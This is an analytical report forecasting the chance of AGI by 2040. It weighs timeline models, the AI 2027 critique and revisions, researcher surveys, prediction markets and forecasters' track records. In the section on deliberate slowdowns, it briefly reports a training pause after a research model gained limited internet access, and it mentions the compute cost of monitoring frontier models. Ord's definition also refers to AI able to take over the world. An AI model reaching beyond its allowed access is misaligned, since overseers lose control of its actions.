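In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the extra speed (the uplift minus 1). The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
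|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Current uplift of 1.5 | 5.2 | October 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.2 | June 2029 |
| Required uplift of 10 | 3.2 | December 2027 |
| Required uplift of 100 | 6.6 | May 2029 |

The required uplift is the most uncertain input, but raising it fivefold adds only a year. The doubling time matters more because it multiplies everything else, and the evidence for it is poor. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported that their coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore doubled about 3.6 times, or about once every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it further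 to give weight to the views of researchers who expect slower growth.

If staff always report three times the true extra speed, the error doesn't affect the estimated doubling time, though the estimate of the current level is still too high. But small errors in the early estimates can change the doubling time a lot. If the true uplift at the start was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the surveys imply 2.6 doublings in seven months instead of 3.6.

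The simple model leaves out slower growth in compute, which would delay the date, and further automation of research, which would bring it forward. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the doubling time would have to average more than 40 months for the Automated Coder to arrive after 2040. This result helps forecast when coding will be automated, but a company could have an Automated Coder long before AI could do most other cognitive work.

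### titotal's critique of AI 2027

The group became widely known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, in which a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than an Automated Coder, arrives in March 2027. The authors first set AGI in 2027 because that was one author's median when they began work. Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that by the time the scenario came out, his median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Many readers nevertheless took the timeline model published with the scenario as the main support for the 2027 date.

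A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined that model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). The central objection was to a curve that received about 40% of the authors' probability. On that curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

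so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028 or the start of 2029. This happens whether AI starts with a horizon of 15 minutes or a billionth of a second, so the measured ability of current systems hardly affects when the curve ends.

titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a few months. When titotal ran the model's research speed-up backwards, it implied that AI progress had become 66% faster since 2022, far more than the 3% to 30% that one of the authors believed. And although the write-up fitted a curve to a research benchmark, the code used dates that the authors had chosen by judgement.

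titotal, a critic of the AI 2027 timelines model, received $500 from its authors for finding mistakes. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that fixing one bug would have moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the authors' own, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

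They still defend faster-than-exponential growth. METR defines a task's length by how long it takes people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. A physicist commenting on the blog replied that an engineer spends perhaps ten years of a career writing software, so a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman.

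I think the authors' argument gives a reason to expect faster growth eventually, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time. A forecaster who uses such a curve should vary that percentage, which was fixed in the original model. Their broader defence is stronger. People have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, and a flawed model with visible assumptions is easier to correct than an intuition.

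### Revisions in both directions

The group replaced the old model in December 2025. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later, to the end of 2031. About two of those years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding. The old model had left out the fact that ideas get harder to find. Including the compute needed for experiments added another year, slower growth in compute and staff added another, and new estimates of inputs such as horizon growth added the last.

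The table shows the authors' overall medians, which include their adjustments to the model's output.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 | A rebuilt model of research automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's horizons |
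| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New uplift and revenue methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The April change reflected both new data and new judgement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortens the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, citing METR's revised tasks and newer models. Kokotajlo also cut his required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that cut alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

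The November change was much larger, and it came less than three months after the August forecasts. Lifland's new date for a harder milestone was at least two years earlier than his previous date for an easier one. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Competent forecasters can revise their dates in both directions, because if they could tell which way their next revision would go, they should already have made it. The size of the revisions indicates how precise the dates are. Lifland's median moved later by about two years, mostly because of changes to the model, and then earlier by about the same amount within eight months. A median such as "November 2027" could easily be wrong by several years, even if every calculation behind it is correct.

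The forecasters' ranges showed their uncertainty better than their medians did. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and that of Brendan Halstead, the third author, ran from January 2027 to January 2050. Kokotajlo's interval ended in April 2030 and seems too narrow, given that his median had just moved by two years in eight months.

### How much agreement between methods is worth

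In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates. He had chosen the inputs before working out the results, so the agreement is more informative than if he had adjusted the inputs until the dates matched. But he chose all the inputs with the same general view of how close AI was to automating coding. All three methods also use the same projection of effective compute, and a single successful product can raise both uplift and revenue.

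If three methods are each typically wrong by three years and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 1.7 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about 2.8 years, so the second and third methods add very little accuracy.

Kokotajlo's fourth check, comparing real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario, is also inconclusive. Second Thoughts notes that the overall pace was as high as 65% of the scenario's mainly because of measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, while uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level.

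The November forecasts use more methods, but these are probably less independent because most of them depend on the same recent acceleration at Anthropic. A straight-line projection of research taste gives July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated gives late 2027, and self-reported labour uplift gives mid-2028.

The authors also reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up overall progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, the figure they derived from METR's report. In those simulations, the median arrival date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. But before that report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. By filtering this way, the authors treated the 1.7 as a fact, although METR's range was wide and AI's share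 was a guess.

A forecaster who trusted the old model might put a prior probability of 4% on a speed-up of at least 1.7 times. Suppose METR would report such a result 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The probability then rises to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. The old model may deserve less trust than this calculation assumes, because the surprising result is also evidence that the model is wrong somewhere. The authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Keeping only the few simulations that match one measurement doesn't fix an error in the model's structure.

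For the 2040 question, the probability left for much later dates matters more than whether coding is automated in 2027 or 2032, and the models are weakest on those later dates. Halstead's model gave nearly a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, which he lowered to 80% because it seemed too confident. The group says its modelling of the step from research ability to general ability is very rough. The group also suggests that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's series began with models from 2019, so this rule supports extrapolating it to about 2033. Beyond that, a forecast for 2040 depends mainly on the estimates of compute, missing abilities and different routes.

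## Weighing surveys, markets and track records

Many people who have never built a timeline model have published opinions on when AGI will arrive. Some know things that no public model includes, such as what a company's unreleased systems can do, but most look at the same news and benchmark charts. For a forecaster who has already worked through that evidence, these opinions are mainly useful as a check on the forecast.

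### The largest survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, it sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents answered in December 2024, but the results didn't come out until September 2026.

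Portfolio lists the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. In the 2023 survey, the combined probability rose from 10% by 2027 to 50% by 2047, or about two percentage points a year. At that rate, the 2024 survey's 50% date of 2042 implies a probability of about 46% by 2040.

That number depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analyst has to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. The choice of merging method matters a lot when people disagree as widely as AI Impacts found. If five researchers give 95%, 90%, 25%, 10% and 5% for 2040, the mean is 45% but the median is 25%.

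Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Those for tasks and occupations differ by more than 50 years, and Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The sample probably makes the date too late. AI Impacts thinks it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the sample was drawn from. People at those companies tend to expect faster progress. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Including more company researchers would bring the date forward but wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company and may own shares in it.

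The survey's age is a bigger problem, because respondents answered before nearly all the results of 2025 and 2026. The forecast date had also moved earlier in three successive rounds. A survey run today would probably give an even earlier date.

Smaller polls are more recent but hard to interpret. In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, about 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. According to Playtech, 52% said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. At least about 18% must have given both answers, so they either expect the breakthrough very soon or had different definitions of AGI in mind for the two questions.

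### Converting a conditional median

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The Institute also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it did, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

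It is easy to read this as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050", but the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. The overall probability is

P(by a given year) = P(before 2100) × P(by that year, if before 2100)

For 2050, this is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, in about 2057.

A straight line between the 2039 and 2050 figures gives a conditional probability of about 27% for 2040, and an overall probability of about 22%. Superforecasters also gave 80% for AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047. If their answers were spread out like the experts', they gave about 27% by 2040. Both results are approximate, because multiplying the median answers to two questions isn't the same as multiplying each person's answers and taking the median.

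Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that 22% is too low for AGI as defined here. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would affect society at least as much as agriculture did. It is hard to see how AI could have that effect without being able to do most cognitive work. Part of the gap arises because the 35% is a mean and the 22% comes from medians. The panel's demanding definition and the requirement that most members agree AGI exists probably explain some of the rest.

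### Metaculus and the trouble with long bets

Metaculus forecasters can change their predictions at any time, so their figures go out of date more slowly. In early 2026, their median for the "general" AI question was about 2033, so they gave it more than a 50% chance by 2040, over twice the LEAP experts' figure. But the forecasters are volunteers who chose to answer a question about AGI, so they probably take the idea more seriously than most people.

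Metaculus mostly rewards accuracy with points. Markets with real money work badly for a date 14 years away. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2040 if AGI exists, and a trader thinks the chance is 60%. If the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the expected payout of 60 cents in 2040 is worth about 35 cents now. Unless the market pays interest, the price will be far below the probability traders assign to AGI. AGI could also make the winnings less valuable by making everyone richer.

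Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with excellent tournament results, avoids some of these problems because its members discuss their reasoning with each other. But its best-known AGI forecast dates from January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out, so it is too old to use as a current estimate.

### Company leaders and Paul Christiano

Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026. These leaders see new models months before the public does. They also need investors, customers and staff to believe their companies are about to build something extraordinary. Some of their dates are goals rather than forecasts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might completely fail to reach it, according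 to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

In November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). His forecast attracted more attention partly because his earlier ones had been moderate. Christiano co-invented a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's AI standards centre.

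Paul Christiano's earlier estimates were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He changed his mind in the autumn of 2026, particularly because of AI's results in mathematics and computer science and METR's report on Anthropic. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that AI will soon automate AI research as it has mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also thinks it "reasonably likely" that progress will continue for another ten years before it slows.

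Superintelligence would also count as AGI, so his forecast implies at least a one in three chance of AGI by 2040 without a slowdown. His full figure must be higher, because AGI could also arrive in the following 13 years. If he kept his old 40% for cases where superintelligence doesn't arrive within the year, the total would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 40%, or 60%. This is only an illustration, and his own figure may well be higher.

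METR's report persuaded some readers more than others. AI Futures now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but thezvi puts the chance of that somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

An individual's forecast is most useful when it gives a whole probability distribution. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Interpolating between the last two gives about 64% by 2040, and his definition is harder to meet than the one used here.

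| Source | When people answered | Probability by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, HLMI | December 2024 | About 46% |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | About 22% |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | About 27% |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Early 2026 | Over 50% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | About 64% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | At least 33% without a slowdown |

### How the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 turned out

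Nobody can check a 2040 forecast yet, but many of the people who made one also made predictions about 2025 and 2026. In October 2026, Todd compared these predictions, including his own as a LEAP panellist, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd, more bullish than most: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
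| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the average of every group: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

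Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that advances they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

The ranking of experts above superforecasters may not last. In the spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public said 2037. Their forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3 to 3.5 hours. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview was in that range before the survey closed.

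Forecasts for mathematics were less accurate. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Alpöge proved one of those problems, the Riemann Hypothesis, with Claude about 14 years before that deadline. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

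Specialists in AI research also underestimated the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, according to Zvi, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but METR's report on Anthropic implied about 1.7.

*AI 2027* is a useful comparison because it describes a deliberately fast scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares actual progress with that scenario, and a score of 1 means that reality kept pace. The overall score was about 0.65 in February. By July, new data had raised it to about 0.75, and Todd reports a range of 0.7 to 0.9.

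Some of that range comes from different ways of averaging the predictions. Grouping them by topic gave 0.58 to 0.66 in February, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The scenario greatly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

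Other predictions clearly expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September and counted four as misses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

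This contradicts Todd less than it seems to. The site features the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely to be extreme, and it counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss. Agents, for example, did become useful to programmers in late 2025. The radiologist prediction is the most relevant to 2040 because it concerned a whole job years in the future, and Todd's six-to-18-month rule would not have helped with it.

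Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't noticeably change GDP or employment by 2026. But Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey in which only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year, even if AI progressed rapidly by 2030. Being right about GDP in 2026 is therefore evidence of good judgement about adoption, but provides little evidence about when AI will be capable of most cognitive work.

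### Why one good year proves little about 2040

Todd's scores mostly depend on whether the faster pace of progress since 2024 would last, which nobody knew in early 2025, so they are less independent of each other than they look. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so anyone who had expected it to was right about maths, coding and time horizons.

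A forecaster who always expects fast progress would also have done well. Suppose half of the people who predicted rapid progress understood why it would be rapid, and the other half were simply optimists. If those who understand do well in a year like this 90% of the time and optimists do well 80%, a good score raises the chance that someone understands only from 50% to 53%.

Accuracy also falls as the date gets further away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The end of 2040, however, is more than 5,000 days away.

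Forecasting accuracy can also depend on the type of question. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions, AI did significantly worse, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Most AGI forecasts are conditional too, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

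Whether AGI arrives by 2040 also depends on things that had little effect on benchmark scores in 2026, such as how long compute growth continues in the 2030s without slowing and whether AI learns to do messy work. People who misjudged progress on FrontierMath could still be right about those.

The LEAP groups underestimated progress on nearly every capability question that has been settled, so some correction is still justified. If AGI takes two-thirds as long as the experts expect, their 22% chance of AGI by 2040 rises to about 35%. If it takes half as long, the chance rises to about 45%. The smaller correction is safer, since errors in forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to forecasts about whole jobs.

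### How far to defer to each group

A group's forecast deserves more weight if it is recent, concerns a similar target, and the group had little to gain from its answer. It deserves less if the forecaster's own model already includes the group's evidence. On that basis, reasonable weights for the 2040 question are 35% for the two LEAP groups together, 25% for the AI Impacts survey, 20% for Metaculus and 20% for individuals who publish their reasoning.

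The weighted average is about 49%, using 35% for LEAP after the smaller correction, 46% for AI Impacts, and guesses of 65% for Metaculus and 60% for the individuals. Without the correction to LEAP, it is about 45%. Some of the forecasts assume no slowdown and others don't, and most of the targets are harder than AGI as defined here. It is better to treat the average as a rough figure than to adjust it for every difference.

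This report gives no separate weight to company leaders' forecasts for 2040. Their forecasts about their own models over the next year or so are useful if readers allow up to three times as long as the leaders predict. Superforecasters and economists deserve more deference on how quickly firms will adopt AI than on what AI will be able to do.

If several well-known people change their minds in response to the same thing, their changes should count as roughly one new piece of evidence. Christiano and the AI Futures group, for example, were largely reacting to METR's report. A forecaster who has already used that report to estimate how much AI speeds up research shouldn't raise the estimate again because Christiano and the group changed their minds.

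## Combining the evidence into a probability for 2040

AGI can arrive by 2040 in two ways. Either the current approach suffices and gets there before the deadline, or it falls short and someone finds a different route in time. The probability therefore needs three inputs:

P = pS + (1 − p)A

Here p is the probability that the current approach can produce AGI, S is the probability that it does so by 2040 if it can, and A is the probability that a different approach produces AGI by 2040 if the current one can't.

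The list of missing abilities gave a p of about 65%. A hazard rate of 7% a year with a three-year lag gave an A of 54% by the end of 2040 and 7% by the end of 2030.

S is a judgement based on the trends and the expected slowdown in compute. Most of the projections have AI reaching a working-year horizon in software before 2035, but the fields that lag furthest could miss 2040, so 85% seems reasonable for 2040. Even software reaches that horizon by the end of 2030 only on the fastest trends, which suggests about 40% for that date. These inputs are illustrative, and readers can replace any of them.

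| p | AGI by the end of 2030 (S = 40%, A = 7%) | AGI by the end of 2040 (S = 85%, A = 54%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 82% |

With p at 65%, the results are 28% for 2030 and 74% for 2040.

In relative terms, belief in scaling matters much more for the 2030 forecast than for the 2040 one. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.9 adds about 20 percentage points in either year, but that more than doubles the 2030 figure and raises the 2040 figure by less than a third. On these inputs, someone certain that the current approach will fail should give AGI only a 7% chance by 2030 but a 54% chance by 2040, because there would be time to find another approach.

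### What separates a sceptic from an optimist

Suppose a sceptic gives p = 0.2, S = 60% and A = 20%, while an optimist gives p = 0.9, S = 97% and A = 81%. Their forecasts for 2040 are 28% and 95%. In the middle rows, the sceptic adopts one of the optimist's inputs and keeps the other two.

| Forecaster | p | S | A | AGI by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.2 | 60% | 20% | 28% |
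| Sceptic with the optimist's p | 0.9 | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Sceptic with the optimist's S | 0.2 | 97% | 20% | 35% |
| Sceptic with the optimist's A | 0.2 | 60% | 81% | 77% |
| Optimist | 0.9 | 97% | 81% | 95% |

These two people differ more on A than on p, although they would probably argue about whether language models are a dead end. The sceptic's forecast is low because they doubt the alternatives as well as scaling. If the sceptic's A were 54% and nothing else changed, their forecast would be 55%. So a researcher who thinks language models will fail, but is confident that their own method will work within ten years, has no reason to give AGI by 2040 a low probability.

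S matters most to the optimist's forecast. Adopting the sceptic's S would lower it by 33 points, while adopting the sceptic's A would lower it by only six, because the optimist rarely needs a different route. Averaged over every possible order of swapping the inputs, A accounts for about 27 of the 67 points between the two forecasts, and p and S for about 20 each.

The central case shows a similar pattern. Raising p from 45% to 85%, its defensible range, raises the 2040 forecast from 68% to 80%. Raising S from 60% to 97% raises it from 58% to 82%, and raising A from 20% to 81% raises it from 62% to 84%.

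### Counting the same evidence twice

In November 2026, a forecaster could read METR's report on Anthropic, AI Futures' new dates and Paul Christiano's warning, and count them as three new reasons to expect AGI sooner. Suppose each would be three times as likely if AGI were coming by 2040 as if it weren't. If the three are independent, they multiply the odds by 27 and raise a prior of 7% to 67%. If the second and third mostly repeat the first, the odds rise only about threefold and the probability is 18%.

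The second calculation is closer to the truth, since AI Futures and Christiano were largely reacting to METR. Several prominent forecasts therefore depend heavily on one judgement that outsiders can't fully check.

According to thezvi, many people who changed their forecasts after METR's report were making up for having ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace of progress. Forecasters who had taken those statements seriously had less to learn from the report.

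Surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all shifted towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues call these methods independent and treat the shift as a stronger signal because it appears in all three. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than three separate confirmations would be, because survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters see the same benchmark results that modellers put into their models.

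Pessimists can make the same mistake when they multiply the probabilities of many requirements. If AGI needs five things and each has a 60% chance, multiplying gives about 8%. But if all five succeed or fail together because they depend on one underlying question, the chance is 60%. A commenter under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected that several of its later points rest on the same assumption, that physical tasks are unusually hard to automate. The commenter argued that even if this were true, AI could still automate research first, so the probability should shift to that path.

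### Routes that share chips and researchers

People are working on scaling and the alternative route at the same time, often with the same kinds of chips, the same investors and researchers from the same companies. The formula obscures this overlap by counting the alternative only if scaling fails.

The formula slightly underestimates the total because a different route might reach AGI first even if the current approach would eventually suffice. If the two were independent and A were also 54% in this case, the chance of AGI by 2040 given that the current approach suffices would rise from 85% to 1 − 0.15 × 0.46, or 93%. The overall forecast would rise from 74% to 79%.

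But they aren't independent, because a war over Taiwan would cut the supply of chips for both. If there is a 20% chance of a shock that lowers S to 60% and A to 35%, the forecast is 51% with the shock and about 70% overall.

The two routes may also fail for the same reason. If the current approach falls short because nobody can give it a good reward signal for messy work, David Silver's agents would need that signal too. A should therefore be the chance that the other route succeeds given that the current approach has failed, in which case the problem is probably harder than it looks now. Lowering A to 40% for this reason reduces the forecast from 74% to 69%.

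Each of these corrections shifts the probability by about five percentage points, some up and some down. A forecaster who applies only the ones that suit their view will be less accurate than one who applies none.

### Allowing for a wrong model

Varying the inputs doesn't account for the possibility that the formula itself misses something. In the August 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists 14 common mistakes, including assuming that AI research is just "hill-climbing". A projection of steady gains on known measures leaves out discoveries that change what researchers are trying to improve.

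One remedy is to estimate the chance that the model is badly wrong and choose another forecast to use in that case. Suppose that chance is one in four, and the fallback is the average of other people's forecasts, roughly 49%. The combined probability is then 0.75 × 74% + 0.25 × 49%, or about 68%.

This correction matters most for extreme forecasts. If someone's argument implies a probability below 1%, and they would say 50% without it, even a 10% chance that the argument is worthless raises their forecast above 5%. The same allowance lowers the optimist's 95% to 91%.

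Using the average of outside forecasts also risks double counting, because many of the forecasters used the same trends. The average protects against errors specific to this calculation, but not against errors that all the forecasts share.

### Why the curve should be wide

A forecaster who starts with a single date for AGI, such as 2032, still has to decide how to spread probability around it. That choice can affect the probability of AGI by 2040 as much as the date does.

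Two forecasters who both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 can still disagree about 2040. If one uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, the chance of AGI by 2040 is more than 99%. If the other uses a curve with a long right tail, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve and there is a 10% chance that AGI takes more than 30 years, the chance by 2040 is 75%.

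A curve that is too narrow can also make the probability too low. A bell curve with a median of 2050 gives a 2% probability of AGI by 2040 if its standard deviation is five years, and 25% if it is 15 years.

Toby Ord makes the general case for wide distributions in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He first argues that well-informed people still disagree. Anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that those who disagree see things more clearly, though among equals they should about half the time. The well-informed people also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

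Ord's second argument is that many of the experts have wide distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but the curve Ord discusses, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was very wide. It peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard this would conclude that Kokotajlo had "no idea when it will happen". That slightly understates what the curve shows, but Ord considers it a much better summary than "four years".

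Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. His curve implies a little over a 50% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2040, and that is a harder target than AGI as defined here.

He published these numbers in the first half of 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. Some of the disagreement in the surveys also comes from old information or different definitions, which makes it a weaker reason for a wide curve. But the size of forecasters' recent revisions is still a good reason to avoid a narrow curve.

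A LessWrong reply to *Broad Timelines* agrees that the distribution should be wide but says that most people should still focus on short timelines. That is advice about where work does the most good, and it doesn't change the probability for 2040.

### Adding a deliberate slowdown

The calculation so far assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which stopped being a safe assumption in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. It paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days.

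Between the two pauses, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow down but added that "progress will still seem fast". Within hours, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Wiblin notes that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have also signed a statement calling for an international effort to build the tools needed to manage the speed of development.

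On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

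It isn't clear how much these steps slow AI development. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research runs continue, and that the company says it will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one, and that the company kept releasing products on schedule. Capabilities also kept rising quickly in the 2026 data, which already include the pauses.

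### A delay of months or a delay past 2040

A delay affects the 2040 forecast only if it moves AGI past the deadline. The table uses the central inputs (p at 65%) and assumes a constant hazard rate of about 14% a year on the scaling route during the 2030s.

| Total delay from deliberate slowdowns | AGI by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Six months | 73% |
| Three years | 65% |
| Ten years | 28% |

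Everything developers did in 2026 belongs in the second row at most. Safety measures that run permanently are similar. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% extra compute. If that compute came out of training, it would set a developer back by less than two months while compute grows fourfold a year, or by five to six months if growth slows to 1.5 times a year.

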